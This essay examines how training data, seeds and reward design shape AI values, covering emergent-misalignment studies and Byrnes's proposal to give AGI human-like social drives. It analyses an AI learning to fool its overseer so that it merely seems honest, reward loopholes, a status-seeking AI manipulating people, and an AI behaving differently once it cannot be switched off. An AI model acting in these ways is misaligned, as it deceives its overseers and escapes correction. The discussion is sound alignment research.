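Different training data can give the same model opposite opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They made training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. One model's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 depending on the training set, where 0.5 means that its answers matched each party's equally often.

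The models often exaggerated the imbalance in their examples. The degree of exaggeration depended partly on the order of two later training stages, one using pairs of better and worse answers and the other using rewards, and was weakest when the rewards came last.

Liu and colleagues also tried to undo a model's learned preferences. A second round of training on ordinary examples, half from each group, made the model agree with both groups about equally again. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, with the same even mixture, left its preferences mostly unchanged. By comparison, the boy who learned to love sport first needed approval for piety alone before his love of piety caught up. These results suggest that the learning method also affects how fast an early preference fades.

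Other research seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models and found that which harmful requests a model refused depended much more on its particular pretraining run than on which of 25 text collections it learned from.

These findings are compatible because the influence of data and seeds, like heritability, depends on how much each of them varies. Liu and colleagues compared training sets that gave opposite answers to the same questions. Large collections of general text are far more alike, so differences between them explain less of the variation in networks' values. A figure from any one experiment therefore shouldn't be taken as the share of a network's values that comes from luck.

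### When a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its general behaviour. In the best-known case, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave hostile or deceitful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both a narrow lesson (write bad code) and a broad one (behave badly), so models from different training runs might learn different lessons.

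In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this on 12 other models, training each with two seeds. They scored each trained model's answers from 0 to 10 for good behaviour and compared them with the answers of a copy trained on secure code. Two models got clearly worse with both seeds, three got worse with only one, and the other seven showed no clear effect.

That count may overstate the role of luck. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse than its comparison copy, which didn't count because it wasn't statistically significant, while Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points worse and did count. Effect sizes do vary between seeds, though. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 points worse with one seed and 4.42 with the other, and two seeds per model are too few to show the full range.

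Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to train a model on risky financial advice without making it behave worse in general by changing how quickly it learned at different points in training. No schedule made it behave much better elsewhere while still learning the advice equally well. The training examples may matter more than the schedule. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that the mix of pretraining data can also affect how broadly a model generalizes from narrow training.

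Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models, using 13 sets of training data. They found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. As with the chicks, a forecaster might predict the general outcome correctly but get the details wrong.

### Do separately trained models want the same things?

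Many models from rival companies have fairly similar preferences, even though luck and data can both change what a network learns to pursue. Researchers usually measure a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between two outcomes many times. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that these preferences become more alike as models get larger. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), most pairs of models leaned the same way on a range of opinions, and models from the same family agreed most. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares eight models' preferences over 15 outcomes and finds that five of the models agreed closely, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95.

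Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which probably explains a good deal of their agreement. The models may have picked up the same preferences from the same human writers, rather than because similar training leads to those preferences whatever the text. In Tooby and Cosmides's terms, that would make the agreement closer to transmitted culture than to evoked culture. It is therefore weak evidence that a given reward has one natural target.

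Later training can also make models' preferences diverge. Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1-70B share the same pretrained weights and differ only in later training, yet their preferences correlated at just 0.05. Llama's preferences correlated at 0.60 with those of DeepSeek, which shares none of its weights. Pretraining mattered more in the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, but it measured biases in reasoning, and its fine-tuning data may have differed less.

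A model's questionnaire answers may also be weak evidence of how it behaves. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that seven models chose consistently enough for researchers to predict about 94 percent of their further choices, but it also found a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour. The pride experiments have the same weakness, since they relied on what people said.

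### How close is the comparison with people?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek loosely compare a network's starting weights to genes and its training levels to the environment. The comparison to genes is weaker, because natural selection has shaped genes over millions of years, while ordinary starting weights are random. The parts of a network most like genes are the ones its programmers choose, such as its layout, learning rule and reward.

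Starting weights could play part of the role of genes if earlier training had shaped them. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers prepared 430 networks in roughly this way. It also notes that networks with the same layout can differ greatly in what they learn easily, depending on their starting weights.

An ordinary random seed is more like the accidents that may make cloned fish differ, which twin studies count under "everything else". Networks help here because researchers can repeat each accident separately. But if Yang and Park's result applies more widely, there may sometimes be no good answer to whether a person's brain or experiences made the difference, because the outcome depends on the combination of the two.

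Training data corresponds to family and culture. The models that Liu and colleagues trained learned the answers in their examples, much as many children adopt their parents' religion. But a child can affect what they learn from, for example by going to a friend's house, while a language model can't affect which text it learns from during pretraining. The maze agents can affect their experience because they choose where to go.

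A more serious problem is that language models learn in the opposite order from people. A baby feels hunger and pain before it knows about football or prayer, and if Byrnes is right, it may also have an innate capacity to enjoy approval. Those drives influence what it pays attention to as it forms a world model. A language model usually learns from human text first and is rewarded afterwards. The text already describes many things that people want, and Zhang and colleagues point out that models also pick up associations with human personas from it. So when a reward model scores "Love" highest, it has probably learned about a human target from people's writing, without any drive of its own towards it.

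Most language models also have nothing like an innate social drive. Human approval often affects their training, but only as a number or a choice between two answers. They have no built-in detector for a pleased face, and no separate system that makes one person's approval matter more than another's. The maze agents come closer in one way, because they learn from a reward from the beginning and are not trained on human text. But they are rewarded for touching an object, and the maze contains no one who could admire them.

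## What would human-like drives in an AI settle, and what would they leave open?

The agents in the maze had no one whose approval they could seek, but programmers could build an AI that does. Byrnes has worked for several years on a proposal for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that would learn the way the brain does, with a reward function written by its programmers. He suggests including something like human social drives in that function, hoping the AI would come to care about people as kind people do.

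A reward function is a small piece of code that strongly affects what an AI learns to do. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a program that learns the board game Othello. If it gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it becomes very good at winning with practice. If the programmer swaps the two numbers, it becomes very good at losing. Nobody knows what reward function to write for a general AI. For example, programmers can penalize a lie only when they catch it, so a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught.

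People also have a reward function, and in *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes takes some hope from the fact that at least a few of them turn out wise and kind. But most of the others have much the same drives, so programmers would need to know what made the difference. Byrnes has also considered giving an AI particular desires directly, such as a wish to obey the law, but thinks that both this and giving it human-like drives have severe problems.

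*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from a scenario in which a research group has built brain-like AGI that is callous and willing to lie. Training takes little computing power, so other groups will have their own within a year or two, perhaps within months. Attempts to stop or pause AI development have failed. The programmers know they have a problem and ask Byrnes what reward function to write. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he offers his ideas as less hopeless than the alternatives.

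The scenario may never arise. At the end of 2025, Byrnes guessed that language models would level off before becoming AGI by his definition, but a year later they are still improving quickly. His proposal is still a useful test of the theory of drives and targets, because it requires someone to say in advance what the drives would attach to.

### Which drives would he copy?

Byrnes would copy two human drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, into an AI. He thinks an AI with only Sympathy Reward would be dangerous, because it would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible and might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. In people, Approval Reward counters this tendency by leading them to respect other people's wishes and take pride in following norms.

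He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights with enemies. Programmers could do this by permanently fixing his model's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". He also sees no use for the drive to feel feared, or for loneliness, play and lust.

Byrnes argues that an AI without spite could still resist bullies, because it could feel sympathy for their victims and plan to help them. He is more worried that leaving out an emotion could damage the rest of the system. In his theory, people recognise others' feelings through their own, so an AI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in others. Perhaps it would need a little spite, or need it only during training. One reader doubted that the friendly half of the system could be separated from the hostile half.

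Byrnes traced the first scoldings to quarrels that briefly turned friends into enemies. An AI that never saw anyone as an enemy might therefore follow norms faithfully but have little inclination to enforce them, which would be another drawback.

Programmers would also have to decide how strong each drive should be. The *Notes* presents an argument between an optimist and a pessimist, who each express part of Byrnes's thinking. The optimist reasons that a very strong Sympathy Reward leads to the heroin and a very weak one does nothing, so some range in between should be useful without overriding everything else. The pessimist replies that this doesn't necessarily follow, and that nobody knows where the range is. There may be no middle range, just as the village that could honour sport or piety always ended up at one extreme, however much its people cared about admiration.

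The pessimist also fears that an AI whose sympathy made it want everyone to feel bliss might respect social norms but gradually change them until people welcomed the heroin. The optimist answers that an AI with foresight would notice what it was doing, and that its pride in respecting people would give it a reason to stop.

### Three things to build

Building these drives into an AI would require three things. First, the AI needs concepts for human feelings, with labels that the reward function can use. This is the problem Turner raised about genes, except that programmers can inspect the network after training.

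Byrnes considers three ways to get the labels and leans towards the second. First, the AI could have human-like feelings and learn to recognise them in others. Second, it could watch many videos of people and form its own concepts of their feelings, which programmers would then find and label. Third, programmers could write the concepts by hand, but he thinks this makes little sense because the hard part is learning how each feeling connects to faces, voices and situations.

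What the AI learned would then depend on whose videos it watched. If Lindquist is right that anger in Japan goes with a wish to mend a relationship, an AI that learned about anger from American films could misread a Japanese family. Byrnes says any of the three methods would benefit from a full account of human emotions and moods, which nobody has.

The second ingredient is a way to make the AI use these concepts when it thinks about people. Programmers could give it detectors for faces and speech, which ordinary software can already provide, and some reward for paying attention to people. They would have to choose how large to make that reward. People vary widely in how much they want company, and an AI with little interest in people would seldom have a chance to earn their approval.

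Finally, thoughts about people's feelings have to trigger the rewards. Videos could do this for sympathy but not for approval, because the people on the screen aren't thinking about the AI. For approval, Byrnes suggests plain conversation in which somebody asks the AI to solve a problem, the AI solves it, and the person is pleased.

### Whose approval, and for what?

Programmers could choose whom an AI admires, which parents can't do for their teenagers. Byrnes imagines programmers picking a man called Hugh, then using software that recognises faces in video to give the AI Approval Reward only for him.

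Suppose Hugh is honest, patient and fond of cricket. The AI now has a reason to take up any of the things Hugh likes, as Carol did with Doris's tastes. Its drive doesn't favour Hugh's honesty over his cricket. If the programmers pick a committee instead, the AI will have more people to please, and they may approve of different things.

Even if the AI concentrates on honesty, it may learn only to seem honest. Hugh approves answers he thinks are honest, and he is sometimes wrong. The AI would find that all the answers he approved seemed honest and that most of them were.

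The Rescorla–Wagner rule, used earlier to divide the credit between sport and piety, shows what this could do. Suppose the learning rate is again 0.2 and the maximum is 1. The AI first gets ten approvals for answers that both are honest and seem honest. Then it discovers that it can fool Hugh, and it alternates false answers with honest ones, starting with a false one.

| | Being honest | Seeming honest |
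|---|---|---|
| After ten approvals for honest answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After ten more for false answers and ten for honest ones | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| In the long run | 0 | 1 |

In the long run, honesty loses all its value to the AI, even though half of the approvals still come for honest answers. The appearance of honesty predicts approval perfectly, so actual honesty adds nothing to the prediction. Honesty would keep some value only if Hugh could catch the false answers, or if the AI stopped learning from his approval before it discovered that it could fool him.

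Byrnes considers stopping the learning early to keep good motives in place, but doubts that they would come first. An AI trying to predict Hugh will quickly notice how it comes across to him, because that affects what he does next. Whether an answer is honest often makes no difference to his immediate reaction. The AI might therefore learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, in which case the equal start assumed in the table would be too optimistic.

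### Starting from curiosity

This is why Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, which starts from a private pleasure instead of other people's approval. He would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and an innate delight in understanding, and hope it came to take pride in being honest and clear with people, as he thinks he did.

Curiosity alone wouldn't make the AI safe, because almost any AI with a goal benefits from understanding the world, including one that wants to take it over. Byrnes wants the AI to have the pride that might grow out of curiosity. His favourite plan uses that pride to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". This AI would read everything people have written, work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI, and tell people what it had found, whether or not they liked it. An AI that mainly took pride in being helpful might flatter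 them instead, because people rarely find it kind when someone keeps pressing a point they have asked to drop.

He would still give this AI some wish for real people's approval. It has to talk to them, and the same wish that makes people flatter one another can also make them respect fairness and democracy.

Byrnes suspects he likes the idea partly because an AI with a temperament like his own feels familiar. He hasn't settled how a private pleasure turns into social pride. If that change requires a mistaken belief about other people's tastes, a clever AI might never develop the pride. He admits that nobody who knew about AI but not about people would think of making a machine honest in such a roundabout way. His pessimist finds this terrifying and expects the scheme to break when the AI meets new technologies or becomes far more powerful than people. His optimist thinks the human example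 may be one case of a simpler principle that nobody has found yet.

Human variation gives another reason for doubt. A dislike of confusion can draw one person to physics, another to chess and another to a conspiracy theory that seems to explain everything. Many curious people also keep what they learn to themselves, or sell it. A reader asked Byrnes how the AI would decide what to be curious about, and suggested that people decide by unconsciously calculating what will raise their status. Byrnes answered that the AI should also have some long-term goals, such as wanting the future to go well. That may be right, but then curiosity doesn't determine what the AI investigates, and the programmers need a way to give it the right long-term goals.

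The desire-first route avoids the problem with Hugh, because the pleasure of understanding something doesn't depend on what Hugh believes. But the evidence that this route leads to honesty is mostly one man's account of himself. Psychologists could look for more evidence by following children over time and checking whether the most curious become more honest than others who care equally about approval.

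### Whom would the AI feel for?

An AI with human-like sympathy could misdirect it in two ways. It might care no more about people than people care about bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources people needed.

Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. These reliably respond to family members but not to bacteria. People differ on the cases in between, such as whether they care about the feelings of flies. Someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or noticing that her friends do.

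Whole cultures may differ too. Byrnes speculates that in the ancient Near East, until some time between 1300 and 800 BC, realistic statues seemed alive to adults and set off their social instincts. Worshippers there fed their idols, dressed them and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, people with the same detectors as ours had social feelings toward objects that most of us now see as lifeless.

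People also avoid thinking about suffering that they could attend to. Byrnes compares this to rubbish in a park. Someone bothered by one piece of litter may pick it up, but someone faced with a whole skip's worth will probably sit somewhere else. Similarly, a person who feels mildly bad about a stranger's pain may help, while one who finds it unbearable may stop thinking about the stranger. Strengthening an AI's sympathy could therefore make the AI less helpful, unless its programmers stopped it from ignoring suffering.

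Byrnes is inclined to tune the AI's detectors to people and leave out animals. The AI would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, and he observes that people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. But treating farm animals better usually does require some sacrifice. Whether the detectors include animals or leave them out, the choice would build one side of an unresolved moral dispute into the AI. Detectors tuned to people could also mistake other things for people, since one that responds to human speech would presumably respond to a chatbot's voice too.

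A reader of the *Notes* raised a subtler danger, that the AI's concern for people might fade with geographical or ideological distance. Much would depend on how fast it faded. If concern fell with the square of the distance, someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much, and if it fell with the fourth power, a ten-thousandth. Such an AI could be devoted to one country and almost indifferent to the rest of the world, and people in that country might not notice anything wrong.

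### Should its reactions keep changing?

Even if the programmers get all of this right on the first day, the AI will keep learning, and Byrnes has found two dilemmas he can't resolve.

One open problem concerns the AI's gut reactions, such as finding a certain kind of act good or honest. The signals that train these reactions are always imperfect. If the AI keeps learning from them, it will eventually meet situations where they no longer match what the programmers meant, perhaps because of a new technology. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimizes for it. If the AI stops learning from the signals, its reactions stay attached to old concepts and gradually lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

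*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers pausing only certain kinds of learning in certain situations. This could help prevent the AI from finding loopholes in its reward, but what it wants would then depend on what it had happened to learn before the pause. The man who loses his faith but still feels sick at the smell of bacon shows the same path dependence.

The other dilemma is whether to make any of the AI's values permanent, such as the belief that torture is wrong. If programmers fix none of them, they can't tell what the AI will want after its technology and ideas have changed. If they fix some, they rule out moral progress on those points, and a rigid rule may fail in a world they never imagined.

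Byrnes tentatively chooses to let the AI keep learning and to leave its values open, mostly because people already do this with the next generation. Nobody knows what it will value, and we generally entrust the world to it anyway. He also hopes the AI would use foresight to protect what it cared about. An AI that mainly gave advice would go through some of these changes in values later than one that acted on its own, though it could still change its mind a great deal just by thinking about philosophy.

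Wei Dai isn't reassured by the comparison with future generations. Dai points out that until now, people could usually repair their parents' mistakes because their parents lacked the technology to do anything irreversible. A powerful AI could permanently lock in its values or destroy the natural world beyond repair. Byrnes largely accepts this serious objection. He expects that a single AI may end up deciding the future, thinks this is bad, and doubts that anyone can prevent it.

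One of his readers proposed a compromise in which the AI would predict where a change to itself would eventually lead before agreeing to it. If a change would end in torture, the AI could then refuse it because torture is bad, and not merely because the change would alter its present goals. This works only if the AI's starting values are already decent.

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, would look for stability outside the AI. She argues that programmers shouldn't extract people's values and embed them in a machine, or rely on a fixed document such as a constitution. Human societies keep revising their shared judgments about what is acceptable, and an AI should be able to understand those judgments and adapt as they change. Such an AI could follow moral progress, but it could also come to accept a practice like footbinding if its society did. And if it were powerful enough to influence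 the norms, it could end up adapting to norms it had shaped itself.

### Could personality research show what to build?

Byrnes next plans to study why people turn out so differently. Some people seek the truth while others say what their listeners want to hear, and programmers want to know how to get the first kind. He compares genes to an AI's source code and an adult's personality to the trained network. He hopes to explain psychologists' many findings about personality by the strengths of different innate drives. Programmers could then copy the settings that tend to produce the personalities they want.

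The twin studies give this plan some support, but identical twins who grow up together often differ a good deal. Copying one admirable person's settings exactly therefore wouldn't guarantee another admirable person, let alone an admirable machine. Programmers would need settings that worked across many histories.

Personality tests may also measure the wrong thing. A questionnaire that asks people how honest they are can't easily separate honest people from those who want to seem honest, which is the difference that matters most here. Researchers would do better to give people a chance to lie without getting caught and see whether they do.

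One reader who had looked into the idea warned Byrnes that he might find nothing, because few studies link personality to particular genes or brain circuits. The project still seems worth doing, partly because it doesn't depend on anyone building brain-like AGI. A negative result would also be useful, since if drive strengths explained little about who becomes honest, that would be a good reason not to rely on them in a machine.

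### Is the human example good news?

The shard theorists Quintin Pope and Alex Turner are encouraged by how people form values. If Turner is right that genes can't directly specify the concept of a friend or a dog, then fairly crude rewards and ordinary learning must be enough to make many people care sincerely about both. Programmers might be able to do something similar in an AI without first defining human values.

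*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* treats evolution's success at instilling a desire for status in humans as similar good news for AI. But a desire for status would be terrible in a powerful AI. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an AI that brainwashes people into adoring it, then alters their brains so they can adore it even more.

These arguments show that a learning system can come to care about others, which some people had doubted. They don't show how often this happens or whom the system will care about. Pope and Turner can cite the many people who love their friends, but a critic can reply that many people who loved their friends also owned slaves.

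Byrnes often makes a more cautious argument. If people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs should be too, and if people aren't, the situation is hopeless anyway. This argument depends on what counts as "sufficiently human-like". Dai replied that at least some people seem able to make progress in philosophy, but nobody knows whether an AI with similar drives could, because nobody understands what that ability consists of. Dai also worried that AIs might conclude, after long reflection, that they should be selfish but cooperate with anyone strong enough to matter, which wouldn't include us. Byrnes doubts that an AI with real compassion would conclude this, since most people would hate a future without friendship and he can't imagine reflection changing how he feels about it.

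Dai's deeper objection is that human values may not be worth copying. If people's morality mostly follows whatever earns status around them, as Dai argued in *Morality is Scary*, a faithful copy of our drives would have the same weakness. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses a related worry, raised by evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, which draws on the idea of giving competing moral views a share of influence, like parties in a parliament. This would guard against relying entirely on one theory, but someone would still have to decide which views to include.

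One of Byrnes's readers argued that the good parts of human morality come mostly from culture, including centuries of careful argument. Before the eighteenth century, very few people felt that everyone's suffering mattered equally, and most who lived alongside slavery accepted it, though their innate drives were presumably the same as ours. The reader would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, than by a randomly chosen person.

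Byrnes replied that people campaign for distant strangers because they feel compassion, but nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. Both sides seem partly right, since compassion helps explain why a campaign against slavery could move people at all, and culture helps explain why it came so late.

The disagreement matters more for AI because it affects what programmers should work on. They should worry most about what the AI reads and whom it argues with if culture has more influence than drives, and about the reward function if drives have more. Cadenas suggests why they may need to work on both. Norms spread through approval and disapproval, which teach only a learner who cares about them. An AI without a drive to care could learn every norm in a culture by reading about it and have no wish to follow any. Language models avoid this to some extent because they learn to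 imitate people as well as to understand them, and Byrnes thinks today's models are basically fine for that reason. But he expects later AIs to learn more from rewards and less from imitation.

### What a child has and an AI would not

In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes says his biggest worry is that human social drives may work well only at human speed, in a human society, where nobody is too powerful. These conditions would have to last as long as the AI was running, and he isn't sure anyone could provide them.

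A child grows up over many years among people who are stronger than she is and can tell when she lies. As an adult she still needs others for food, work and company, and she can't take over the world alone or rewrite her own mind. A powerful AI might not need anyone, and might think too fast for people to respond to what it did. People also differ, so someone with a terrible idea usually meets others who oppose it, whereas a thousand copies of one AI might all have the same idea.

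Byrnes isn't sure how much of human decency depends on these restraints. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. His pessimist concludes that an AI too clever to get caught would have no reason to be honest. His optimist notices that Byrnes worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, but will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. That looks more like pride in being honest than fear of punishment. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But even Lee still needed other people, so his example is weak evidence about an AI that doesn't. Byrnes concludes that some pride could survive extreme power, but only under the right conditions.

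Programmers would have some advantages over parents. They could leave out spite, adjust the strength of each drive and choose whose approval counts. They could look inside the AI for signs that it valued seeming honest more than being honest. And if training is as cheap as Byrnes assumes, they could raise the same AI thousands of times with different random seeds and experiences, and see how often it turned out badly.

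Testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a thousand runs, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That many runs might be practical, but testers could safely do them only on AIs that people could still switch off. An AI that behaved well in all 3,000 might behave differently once nobody could switch it off.
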